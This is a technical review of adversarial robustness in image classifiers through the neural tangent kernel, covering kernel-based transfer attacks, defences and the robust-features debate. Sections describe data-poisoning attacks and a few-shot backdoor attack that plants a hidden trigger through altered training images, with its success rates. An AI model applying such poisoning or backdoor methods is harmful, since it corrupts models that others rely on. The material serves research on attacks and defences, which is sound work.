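I think computing adversarial examples from the kernel is more useful for science than for real attacks, because the attacker can compute them before the target network starts training. If these examples work, the network's weak points are determined mostly by its architecture and data and depend little on its random starting weights.

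### The transfer experiment

To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units and a frozen output layer. They used squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100,000 steps, each on the whole training set, and repeated the training from three random seeds. They kept the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks and attack bounds as in the tests of single features.

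During training, they compared the network's loss gradient with the kernel's by cosine similarity (1 means the same direction). This required matching the network's epochs to the kernel's training time, so they aligned epoch 1,000 with a point in the kernel's training time by hand and assumed a linear relation from there. They then attacked each network twice, once with FGSM on the network's own gradients and once with adversarial examples computed from the kernel.

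The published plots can't be read exactly. For MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe's supplement plots the similarity on an axis from 0.70 to 1.00 and the robust accuracy on an axis from 0 to 2%, for both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, they report very strong alignment throughout training. The kernel's adversarial examples lowered accuracy about as much as the network's own, and both eventually reduced it to 0%.

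The cosine similarity between the kernel's gradient and the network's can be used to estimate how strongly the kernel attack affects the network. Suppose the network is linear within the bound and the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero. Then the change in the network's output under the kernel's perturbation equals the change under the network's own FGSM perturbation multiplied by the cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.70, the kernel attack with bound $\epsilon$ has the same effect as the network's own attack with bound $0.7\epsilon$. The two accuracy curves will therefore look the same wherever 70% of the bound is already enough to fool the network.

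MNIST is an easy test because changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4, while a typical digit image has a length of about 9. Even a much worse attack might succeed with a bound this large. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because the perturbation is only about 6% as long as an image with typical pixel values of 0.5.

Two other choices limit the conclusion. Tsilivis and Kempe say the kernel attack is as effective as white-box attacks in this regime, but they compared it with FGSM, not PGD. The choice of attack doesn't matter once accuracy has reached zero, but it could matter earlier in training. They also subtracted the network's initial output from the quantities they measured. An attacker without the weights can't know this random output, but its effect should be modest because the starting weights are small (standard deviation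 0.01).

The gradients from different seeds all lay close to the kernel's gradient. This may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of the same architecture, since each network's gradient is the kernel's gradient plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent, two networks whose gradients each have a similarity of 0.8 with the kernel's gradient have a similarity of about 0.64 with each other. The kernel would then be a better source of transferable examples than a second trained network, but the experiment did not compare the two.

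### How one perturbation divides among the features

An FGSM perturbation doesn't split into features, but its effect on the output does. To first order, the attack moves the output towards the wrong label by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and feature $i$ contributes

$$\epsilon\sum_{j}\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_j}\right)\frac{\partial f_{t,i}}{\partial x_j}$$

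where $f_{t,i}$ is the feature multiplied by the share of it that training has fitted by time $t$. A contribution can be negative if the feature's gradient mostly opposes the overall pattern of signs. The attack then strengthens that feature's vote for the correct label.

In the four-point example, the attack moves the converged prediction by 1.1, and the brittle feature $5x_2$ contributes 91% of that change. At $\eta t=0.25$, the same attack moves the output by only 0.105, and the brittle feature contributes about 9%. The perturbation is identical at both times because the signs of the gradient entries don't change, but the brittle feature responds to it much more strongly at convergence.

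Tsilivis and Kempe show each feature's contribution to the gradient for a photograph in a row of pictures, but don't give the contributions as numbers. They also show how the total gradient changes during training, using the loss gradients of the kernel and of networks of both widths for one CIFAR-10 image at epochs 100, 1,000 and 100,000 (the caption gives the last as 10,000). The kernel and network gradients look alike at each stage, and Tsilivis and Kempe describe the gradient as evolving "from coherence to noise".

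This follows from the formula. Early in training, $f_t(x)\approx\eta t\,\Theta(x,X)^{\top}Y$, which does not involve the inverse Gram matrix. With a linear kernel and classes of equal size, the gradient is then proportional to the average car image minus the average airplane image, which is a smooth and recognizable picture. By the end of training, the weight on each feature's gradient has grown by a factor proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. The weight grows most for features along which the training images hardly vary, and in photographs these are mostly fine pixel patterns.

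A single image is weak evidence for a general trend, but a theorem by Hou and colleagues also supports it. For regression with noisy labels, they measure the largest squared error that an attacker can cause within a given radius. If a kernel-regime network stops training at the right time, this error attains the best possible rate. One part of the error grows with the square of the radius when the target is sufficiently smooth, and the other part shrinks as the sample grows. If training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly, the worst-case error diverges. However, the theorem concerns numerical error, and a large change in output does not necessarily change a classification.

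### Would the attack work on ordinary networks?

The networks in the transfer experiment were built to stay near the kernel regime, which may make them unusually easy to attack. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks in which each neuron's weights stay within a constant divided by $\sqrt m$ of their random starting values, where $m$ is the width. It proves that, for inputs of length 1 with $d$ coordinates, one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ very probably flips the prediction, whatever the training method. At CIFAR-10 size, that step is about 1.8% of the input's length, well below the 6% allowed in the transfer experiment.

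The theorem doesn't apply to images of that size. It requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For $d=3{,}072$, the minimum is about 230 million and the maximum is about 960 times the constant. If the constant is 1, the input needs roughly three million coordinates before any width satisfies both conditions. The accompanying experiments are therefore more relevant. Robust accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of about the predicted size, and it rose when Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values. An attack that succeeds in the kernel regime may therefore work less well outside it.

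No later work seems to directly test the training-free attack on an ordinary deep network. The closest experiment is by Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three layers of 100 sigmoid units to distinguish the digits 7 and 1, using cross-entropy and a standard optimizer. They then computed the empirical NTK of each trained network and used it in a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They attacked both the network and the support vector machine with seven steps of PGD, tested each one's adversarial examples on the other, and repeated the tests with examples from independently trained models.

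The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks they came from. Under several kinds of attack, their errors also grew differently as the bound increased. So even a kernel taken from the trained network can give a badly wrong estimate of the network's robustness. But this isn't quite a test of the 2022 attack, which uses the kernel at infinite width and needs no trained weights.

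Engel and colleagues also view the 2022 results less favourably than Tsilivis and Kempe did. They note that the similarity between the two gradients falls during training, and conclude that the infinite-width kernel is a poor substitute for a network under attack. This conclusion is too strong for the wide networks in that experiment, because adversarial examples computed from the kernel kept fooling them as the similarity fell. It seems reasonable for a practical network, whose kernel changes much more.

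Memory and computing time are further obstacles. When the kernel has a simple formula, its derivatives are manageable, but the Gram matrix for a million training images has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. For architectures without a formula, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest averaging the kernels of several randomly initialized networks and applying automatic differentiation to the result. Engel and colleagues needed 389 GPU hours to compute a simplified kernel for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, and 1,371 hours for the 34-layer version. Those figures don't include derivatives with respect to the input.

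The empirical NTK contains gradients of the network, so attacking it requires second derivatives. For a ReLU network these are zero or undefined everywhere, which is why Engel and colleagues used sigmoid units.

### Attacking the training data instead

A year before the transfer experiment, *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) used the NTK to alter training images rather than test images. The attack makes small changes to the training images and keeps their labels correct, so that any network trained on them does badly on clean images. The owner of a photo collection could use this to make the photos useless to people who train on them without permission.

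Finding such changes normally takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to work out how each one affects the whole course of training. The kernel formula avoids this by giving the trained prediction directly as a function of the training images, so Yuan and Wu could follow its gradient to raise the error on a validation set. They took ten signed gradient steps, keeping every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image within 8/255 of its original value. They divided the training set into blocks of 4,000 images to keep the matrices manageable, and the whole computation took about five hours.

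The target networks included ResNet18 and DenseNet121, a deeper convolutional network, both trained with cross-entropy and data augmentation. The table gives their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for several values of $t$, the training time the attacker assumes in the kernel formula. The kernel here came from a small convolutional architecture.

| Training images | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 |
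| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 91.92% | 92.71% |
| Perturbed, $t=1$ | 34.74% | 43.54% |
| Perturbed, $t=8$ | 33.29% | 37.79% |
| Perturbed, $t=512$ | 44.75% | 50.17% |
| Perturbed, $t\to\infty$ | 81.45% | 83.16% |

As $t$ increased, the perturbations changed from simple and low-frequency to fine and high-frequency, just as the gradients changed from coherent to noise-like. Yuan and Wu explain that the fine perturbations did little harm because they take effect late, after most networks have stopped training.

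Attacks that work on the kernel don't always transfer so well to the real network. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) describes an attack that plants a hidden trigger by altering a few training images, so that the network gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. With three altered images, the trigger worked on 74.1% of new images in the kernel model but on only 13.8% in the real network. A simpler baseline reached 7.1%.

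Newer methods lower test accuracy more than Yuan and Wu's attack does. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images protected by the attack and got 55.32% test accuracy, compared with 30.76% for the strongest competing method. Adversarial training largely removed the protection. With a bound of 4/255, a network trained on the perturbed images reached 83.41%, close to the roughly 85% it typically reaches on clean data.

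They also fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the training images. It classified 48.04% of the clean images correctly and 99.79% of the perturbed ones. The perturbations add a pattern from which almost any model can predict the label, and a network can learn this pattern instead of the content of the photographs. The attack's success against ResNet18 is therefore weak evidence that the kernel resembles ResNet18 closely enough to predict its adversarial examples.

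## How far does the decomposition explain the robust-features account?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to alter. Their account makes four claims: brittle, predictive features exist; standard classifiers rely on them; the features belong to the data rather than to a particular model; and attacks work by changing them. NTK features are good evidence that brittle features exist and that networks in the kernel regime use them. They are much weaker evidence that the features belong to the data, and they don't capture attacks that exploit one network's random starting weights.

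### Do brittle, predictive features exist?

Useful non-robust features clearly exist in the kernels that Tsilivis and Kempe studied, although any single NTK feature may still be a mixture of the kind Goh described.

The wrong-label experiment is less open to that objection. Jennifer Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and their networks again scored far above chance on the real test images. Networks trained with random target classes scored 62.0%, close to the original result, and those trained with the fixed rule scored 33.4%, about ten points below the original result for that rule.

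The kernel provides explicit functions only for an idealized network. The retraining experiment uses ordinary networks but does not isolate individual features, so it is still unclear whether the non-robust features of an ordinary network resemble the ones in the kernel.

### Do standard classifiers rely on them?

The kernel prediction relies on brittle features by construction, but it is harder to measure how much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from them. One rough estimate is the accuracy a network loses when adversarial training penalizes their use. On the five medical datasets of Mouton and colleagues, this loss ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. But adversarial training is also harder for other reasons, so brittle features may not account for the whole loss.

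Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone classified 5,002 of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network alone classified 2,140 correctly. They argue that brittle cues help the standard network on the larger group and mislead it on the smaller one. Filtering out fine detail raised the standard network's accuracy on the smaller group from 0% to 31.8%, and a stronger filter lowered its accuracy on the larger group from 100% to 23.7%.

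Part of this is explained by how Zhang and colleagues chose the groups. They chose them by whether the standard network was right, so its accuracy could only rise on one group and only fall on the other. Many of these photographs probably lie near the decision boundary, where almost any change to the image can change the network's answer. Cropping 2% of the image moved 738 of the 2,140 photographs out of the smaller group and 873 new ones in, as one would expect of borderline cases.

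Even if brittle features mislead the network on some images, that is consistent with the account, because a feature that favours the correct label on 60% of images favours the wrong one on the other 40%.

### Do the features belong to the data or to the model?

A feature is a function of the input. Its usefulness depends only on the distribution of inputs and labels, and its robustness depends on that distribution and the allowed perturbations. Neither depends on a network, so in this sense every feature belongs to the data. The stronger claim is that the data determine which of the many predictive functions a network will use. NTK features can't establish this by themselves, because they depend on the architecture as well as the data.

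The earlier four-point example, with features $0.5x_1$ (robust) and $5x_2$ (brittle), shows how much the model can matter even when the data stay the same. Suppose the network first multiplies the second input coordinate by 20. Its kernel is then $x_1x_1' + 400\,x_2x_2'$. The two features don't change, but the brittle one's eigenvalue rises from 0.04 to 16, above the robust one's 12, so training now fits the brittle feature first. If the network instead ignores the second coordinate, only $0.5x_1$ remains, and this classifies all four points correctly even under attack.

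Agreement between kernels is therefore informative only to the extent that the kernels differ. The seven that Tsilivis and Kempe compared are mostly closely related, so their agreement could reflect a bias shared by these architectures. One could also recompute the features from a second sample of photographs, since kernels computed from the same training images may agree on an accidental pattern in those images.

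Zhang and colleagues found much less agreement between ordinary networks, though they compared misclassified images rather than features. For each architecture, they listed the photographs that only the adversarially trained version classified correctly. Of the photographs on at least one of two architectures' lists, typically less than 15% were on both, so lists of equal length would share at most about a quarter of their entries. Attributing this low overlap to architecture would also require knowing how much the lists differ between networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights.

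### How can mislabelled images teach the right labels?

For the kernel regime, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) explains where the class information in the wrong-label experiment comes from. The analysis covers two-class problems and very wide two-layer networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and a frozen output layer, trained in infinitely small steps. The data can have any distribution.

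The first network trains on $N$ correctly labelled inputs $x_k$ for a time $T$. The attacker then moves each input $x_n$ one gradient step of length $\epsilon$ towards a target label $\tilde y_n$. In the simplest case, where the loss is minus the label times the output, the perturbation is

$$r_n \;\propto\; \tilde y_n\left(\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n\right)$$

For ReLU networks, $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The remainder $\xi_n$ stays small while the sum grows with training time and input dimension. A perturbation that looks like noise is thus close to a weighted sum of all the training inputs, with each input's correct label as its sign. A single perturbation can therefore encode label information from the whole training set.

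A second network can recover this information even when the target labels are random. Suppose $\Phi$ is constant and the remainder is negligible, so that every perturbation is $\tilde y_n\epsilon u$ for the same unit vector $u$. Early in training, a linear classifier's weights are proportional to the sum of its training inputs multiplied by their labels:

$$\sum_{n}\tilde y_n\,(x_n+\tilde y_n\epsilon u)=\sum_{n}\tilde y_n x_n+N\epsilon u$$

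The target label appears twice in the perturbation term and cancels, because its square is 1. The images have random signs, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt N$. With 50,000 images of length 28 (about right for CIFAR-10) and perturbations of length 0.5, the image term has a length of about 6,300 and the perturbation term has a length of 25,000.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the two networks make the same prediction on a new input. An explicit approximation of each network must give an output far enough from zero, and the two outputs must have the same sign. Requiring the signs to agree comes close to assuming the conclusion, but one can check this condition from the data without training either network. If $\Phi$ were constant, the signs would always agree.

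An earlier theorem, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), holds for networks of any width but requires the training inputs to be nearly perpendicular to one another. It also covers perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs, so the second network can learn the classes without seeing a natural image.

These results have limits. The newer theorem requires a width that grows at least with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million, although 100 neurons were enough in an experiment with 100-dimensional artificial data. In a two-layer network the perturbation consists of whole training images, whereas a deep network may respond to more abstract patterns.

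More importantly, the theory doesn't show that the information in the perturbations is brittle, a question the earlier paper explicitly sets aside. For the four points, the label-weighted sum is $(6,\,0.2)$, almost entirely along the robust coordinate. The simple loss gives every training input the same influence throughout training, so training with it resembles the start of ordinary regression, before the brittle feature has grown.

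The fixed-rule version of the experiment is better evidence about brittle features, and for a linear model trained to convergence one can work it out exactly. Let $w$ be weights that fit labels of $\pm1$ perfectly. Move every training point by a length $\epsilon$ towards the opposite label, flip all the labels, and fit a new regression starting from zero. The new weights are

$$w' = \frac{w}{\epsilon\|w\|-1}$$

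The denominator is positive exactly when the attack has flipped the first classifier's prediction on every training point. The second classifier then agrees with the first everywhere, even though all its training labels were wrong. For the four points and $\epsilon=0.4$, the second classifier is $0.495x_1+4.95x_2$, almost the same as the first, $0.5x_1+5x_2$.

This happens only if the second regression trains long enough. At the start, its weights are proportional to $(-5.84,\,1.39)$, so it gives the robust coordinate the wrong sign and misclassifies all four original points. It recovers only after fitting the direction with the small eigenvalue. This small case reproduces the pattern that Ilyas and colleagues found with the fixed rule.

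### Are brittle features useful under other learning methods?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under many learning methods, not only supervised classification. They compared brittle features to the meaningless trigger in a backdoor attack.

They used the procedure from the robustified-image experiment to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They then trained models on each version with ordinary supervised learning and with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. For each method, they trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations and tested it on real images.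 The scores below are the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method trained on real images.

| Dataset and learning method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst of the four methods | 0.672 | 0.134 |

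Brittle features lose much more of their value than robust ones when the learning method changes. Adversarial examples likewise transferred poorly between learning methods, even when both methods used a ResNet-50, but they transferred well between three supervised architectures.

This is a serious problem for the idea that brittle features are as generally useful as visible ones, but it doesn't show that they carry no information about the label. If a method reaches 80% on real CIFAR-10 images, a relative score of 0.307 corresponds to about 25%, still well above guessing. Methods that don't use labels would miss brittle features because the visible content of the non-robust images, which belongs to another picture, dominates the pixels, and without labels there is little reason to keep a faint signal. In the four-point example, principal component analysis would keep $x_1$ and discard $x_2$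 as a minor variation, although the sign of $x_2$ gives three of the four labels.

I think the results count mainly against the stronger claim that the data alone determine which features a model uses. They don't affect the original definition of usefulness, because that definition concerns how well a function correlates with the label, not how easily a given method finds the function.

Crawford and colleagues replied to another finding by Li and colleagues, that networks trained on robustified images resist strong attacks poorly. Li and colleagues had concluded that robust features alone may not be enough. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment, such a network kept only 2.0% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most successful attacks on it also affected copies trained from other random seeds. Crawford and colleagues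 concluded that the network had learned brittle features again from the supposedly robust images, because features depend on how a model processes its input as well as on the dataset. This supports the role of brittle features but weakens the claim that they belong to the data alone. It doesn't address the poor results under other learning methods.

### Do attacks work by changing brittle features?

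The NTK features add up to the whole prediction, so almost by definition every successful attack on the kernel changes some of them. The robust-features account makes the stronger claim that attacks change patterns which also predict the label on new data.

Adversarial examples can exist without such patterns. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most two-layer networks with random weights are vulnerable before any training. The kernel formula can't describe this vulnerability, because averaging over random starting weights removes the peculiarities of a single network.

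Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks exploit such peculiarities, which they call adversarial bugs. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and recorded how much each successful adversarial example changed the average output of four copies trained from other seeds. A score of 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the original and target classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, meaning that they barely changed the copies' average output. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that keeps the loss low even after small changes to the weights.

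| Attack bound | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the usual bound of 8/255, almost every attack changes something that the copies share, as the account predicts, but at the smallest bound most successful attacks don't. Sharpness-aware minimization reduced the share of bugs, but the average perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. The two kinds of weakness therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

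They also built attacks that fooled one network but not its copies, following an idea from Preetum Nakkiran. A new network trained on these images with the target labels scored only 11.3% on the real test set, or 7.8% with the fixed rule, so the perturbations carried almost no usable information about the classes.

One weakness of the measure is that a pattern shared between copies may not predict labels on new data. In the kernel regime, very wide networks trained on the same images learn nearly the same function, so they also share any patterns that occur in those images by chance. Training the copies on separate samples of images would give a better test.

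Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way the model represents features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. If an attacker activates 50 unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with a target feature by 0.1, the target's activation changes by 0.5. On this view, a perturbation can carry class information because it combines many useful features, and it misleads the network because those features overlap.

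In small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally increased vulnerability and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations using a small number of active features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

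Superposition may well make practical networks more vulnerable, but it can't be the only cause. The linear model in the four-point example has no hidden neurons in which features could overlap, and an attack within the allowed bound still flips all its predictions through the $5x_2$ term.

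## Does discarding the brittle features make a classifier robust?

If brittle features cause much of a classifier's vulnerability, an obvious defence is to delete them. This is easy to try with a kernel, because its prediction is a sum of features. In the four-point example, deleting $5x_2$ leaves $0.5x_1$, which classifies every point correctly even under attack. On images, deletion gives some robustness with two classes but fails with ten.

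### Deleting features from the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe used their robustness scores for single features to rank a kernel's features, then rebuilt the kernel machine from the $r$ most robust ones. If $S_r$ is the set of features they kept, the new prediction is

$$f'_r(x)=\Theta(x,X)^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_r}\lambda_i v_iv_i^{\top}\Big)^{+}Y=\sum_{i\in S_r} f_i(x)$$

where the plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse. The remaining features keep their original eigenvalues, so nothing is retrained. The result is the old sum with some of its terms crossed out.

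For cars and airplanes, discarding the brittle features produced some robustness. One value of $r$ worked best, and the pattern looked similar for other kernels. For the ten MNIST digits, no value of $r$ gave both good clean accuracy and robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that the robust features of an ordinary model are probably not enough for robust classification, and that something like adversarial training is necessary, at least for the models they studied. They published accuracy curves rather than numbers, so the size of the gain on cars and airplanes is hard to state.

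They attacked each reduced model in two ways. A transferred attack computes the perturbation on the full kernel and applies it to the reduced model, while a direct attack computes it on the reduced model. The direct attack is the fairer test, because much of a transferred perturbation may fall on features the reduced model no longer uses. In the four-point example, the full prediction has weights $(0.5, 5)$, so its worst perturbation of a given Euclidean length puts only about 10% of that length along the first coordinate. This perturbation moves the reduced classifier $0.5x_1$ about a tenth as far as a direct attack would, making the classifier look ten times as robust as it is.

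The ranking can also favour useless features, such as one that gives every photograph the same sign. Even a perfect ranking would not guarantee a robust classifier, because the sum of robust features can be fragile. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two features, and an attacker can simultaneously push the first by 0.50 and the second by 0.55 towards the wrong label. The table gives each feature's output on four training inputs, two from each class. Each output is multiplied by the label, so a positive number is a correct answer.

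| Input | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.2 → 0.70 | −0.2 → −0.75 | 1.0 → −0.05 |
| B | 0.6 → 0.10 | 0.4 → −0.15 | 1.0 → −0.05 |
| C | 0.4 → −0.10 | 0.6 → 0.05 | 1.0 → −0.05 |
| D | −0.2 → −0.70 | 1.2 → 0.65 | 1.0 → −0.05 |
| Correct | 3 of 4 → 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 → 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 → 0 of 4 |

Both features are useful and count as robust, so discarding brittle features removes nothing, yet the classifier still fails on every input under attack. On inputs A and D, the two features partly cancel each other, while the attacker's changes to them add up. A linear kernel on suitable points in the plane has exactly these NTK features, so this failure is possible even when every feature meets the definition of robust.

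Having ten classes probably makes the problem worse. A single NTK feature can predict only two classes, so a classifier for ten digits has to compare scores that combine several features. An attacker can then succeed by changing which score is highest, without reversing the sign of any feature. The attack on MNIST was also almost ten times as large, so the failure on digits may be due as much to the size of the attack as to the features.

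### A limit for every choice of weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that for one kind of data, no choice of weights on its fixed list of functions makes a tangent-kernel model robust. Deleting features is one way of choosing those weights, so it can't make the model robust on that data either.

The data follow a sparse coding model, $x=Mz+\xi$, where $M$ is an orthogonal matrix and $\xi$ is noise. The hidden vector $z$ has $d$ independent coordinates, of which only about $k$ are nonzero. Each nonzero coordinate has a size between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates, with weights of similar size. The negative result holds even in the simplest case, where $x=z$ with no noise and a linear classifier can therefore label every clean input correctly.

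A simple example shows why that linear classifier is fragile. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, of which 25 are $\pm0.2$ and the rest are zero, and its label is the sign of their sum. The sum is typically about 1 in size and never more than 5. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.001 can shift the sum by 10, which is enough to reverse the label of any input. Nearly all of this shift comes from coordinates that were zero. A better classifier would ignore every coordinate smaller than 0.1 in size and sum the rest. The same attack could then shift the sum by only 0.025, which is never enough to change its sign.

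This solution needs a separate threshold for each coordinate. A ReLU network can learn such thresholds by aligning its neurons with the coordinates, but in the kernel regime the neurons stay close to their random starting weights. The tangent-kernel model is

$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle v_i,x\rangle\, g_i(x)$$

where $g_i(x)$ measures whether neuron $i$ is active and depends on a random mixture of all the coordinates. Only the weights $v_i$ are free. The theorem lets the width $m$ be any fixed power of $d$, takes $k$ to be a small power of $d$, and allows the attacker to change each coordinate by $k^{-100}$. Every choice of the $v_i$ then has a robust error of at least about 50%, no better than a coin flip. This covers weights from ordinary regression, feature deletion, early stopping and adversarial training alike. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training of a two-layer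 ReLU network with moving weights can withstand changes of nearly $k^{-1.75}$, which is far larger.

The theorem doesn't apply to inputs of realistic size. The kernel model can also represent linear classifiers, which withstand changes much smaller than $1/d$, so the result can hold only if $k^{100}$ is at most roughly $d$. Even $k=2$ would require inputs with about $10^{30}$ coordinates. The proof shows that fixed features can make robustness impossible on data that a trained network handles well, but it doesn't show whether they do so on photographs.

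The same paper suggests that deleting whole features may be the wrong approach. In the sparse coding model, ordinary training gives many neurons a large component along one hidden coordinate and small components along all the others, which together form a dense mixture. With the numbers above, and setting an unspecified constant to 1, the weight on each of the other coordinates is about $k/d=0.0025$. On a clean input, the mixture contributes about 0.0025 and the main component contributes 0.2. If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.01, the mixture contributes 0.25, while the main component changes by 0.01.

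Such a neuron is a mixture in Goh's sense, and deleting it would also remove its robust part. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training instead removes the dense mixture and leaves most of each neuron's weights nearly unchanged. They call this feature purification.

### Early stopping as gradual deletion

Deletion multiplies each feature by either 0 or 1. Stopping training at time $t$ multiplies feature $i$ by $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, which shrinks the features with the smallest eigenvalues most. Early stopping requires no attack and no ranking of the features. However, it keeps brittle features with large eigenvalues and suppresses robust features with small ones.

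The theorem by Hou and colleagues that early stopping gives the best possible rate applies to regression, where a method learns a function $f^*$ from $n$ noisy measurements of its value. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$, and the adversarial risk of a learned function $\hat f$ is

$$R_A(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big]$$

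The inputs lie in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere. The noise is independent of the inputs, has mean zero and rarely takes extreme values. The target belongs to a Sobolev class of order $s$, which limits the size of its derivatives up to that order. For the worst target in the class, the lowest risk that any method can achieve is proportional to

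$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

A wide ReLU network reaches this rate if $s>d/2$ and training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, in units where the learning rate is $1/n$.

The term with $r$ appears for every method, because the definition compares the output at the changed input with the true value at the original one. Even the true function has a positive risk unless it is flat. With $d=5$, $s=3$ and $r=0.05$, and ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at about 59,000 examples. Beyond that number, more data helps little, because most of the remaining risk comes from the attack.

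Overfitting adds a different kind of error. If training continues until the network reproduces every noisy measurement, the attacker can move an input to a nearby training point where the noise was unusually large. The number of training points within reach is roughly proportional to $nr^d$. For Gaussian noise and a bounded target, Hou and colleagues proved that the risk is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$ as $nr^d$ grows without limit. This bound grows slowly. The square of the largest noise value is typically about 10 times the noise variance among 1,000 values, and about 24 times among a million.

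The same lower bound applies once training time exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$. With $n=400$, $d=5$ and $s=3$, the best stopping time is about 26, but the bound proves harm only after about 530,000. The theorems do not establish what happens between these times.

In experiments with the exact kernel formula, adversarial risk first fell and then rose during training. This happened on two artificial datasets and a medical dataset with ten variables, for perturbations of size 0, 0.02 and 0.05. Since the error rose even at size 0, where there is no attack, part of the benefit of early stopping is that it avoids fitting noise.

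However, good average accuracy does not guarantee low adversarial risk. Hou and colleagues also studied a kernel with a narrow spike added. This kernel can fit noisy data exactly and still approach the true function on average as the sample grows, but its adversarial risk diverges. They also tried averaging predictions over randomly perturbed inputs after discarding extreme values. This kept the risk stable on one-dimensional data but worked poorly on the other two datasets.

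Early stopping can be optimal in the regression setting, even though keeping only robust features failed on MNIST, because the features that training fits last in regression mostly reproduce noise. Suppressing them therefore does little harm. MNIST labels contain very little noise, and many of the brittle features there help classify new digits, so deleting them loses useful information.

The theory also fits images poorly. For 784 pixels, the target must have a smoothness above 392, and the condition for divergence cannot be met in practice because $r^{784}$ is about $10^{-236}$ when $r=0.5$.

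Early stopping can also have no effect on robustness. In the earlier example where a faint texture alone determined the label, the converged prediction was $10x_2$. Stopping early multiplies this by a positive number below 1, which doesn't change its sign, so the same small shift in texture flips the classification at every stage of training.

### Adversarial training with a fixed kernel

Another option is to keep all the features and use adversarial training to change how the network combines them. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) extends the kernel equations to adversarial training to explain robust overfitting, in which a network first gains robustness and then loses some of it on new data as training continues.

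A fixed bound on the perturbation is awkward to handle in a differential equation. Fu and Wang removed it and controlled the attack's strength through its own learning rate, $a_i$ for example $i$, with the attack running for a fixed time $S$. They also replaced the gradient of the current network with respect to its input by the gradient at initialization. With squared error and a single output, the attack then multiplies the network's error on example $i$ by

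$$g_i=\exp\big(a_i S\,\|\nabla_x f_0(x_i)\|^2\big)$$

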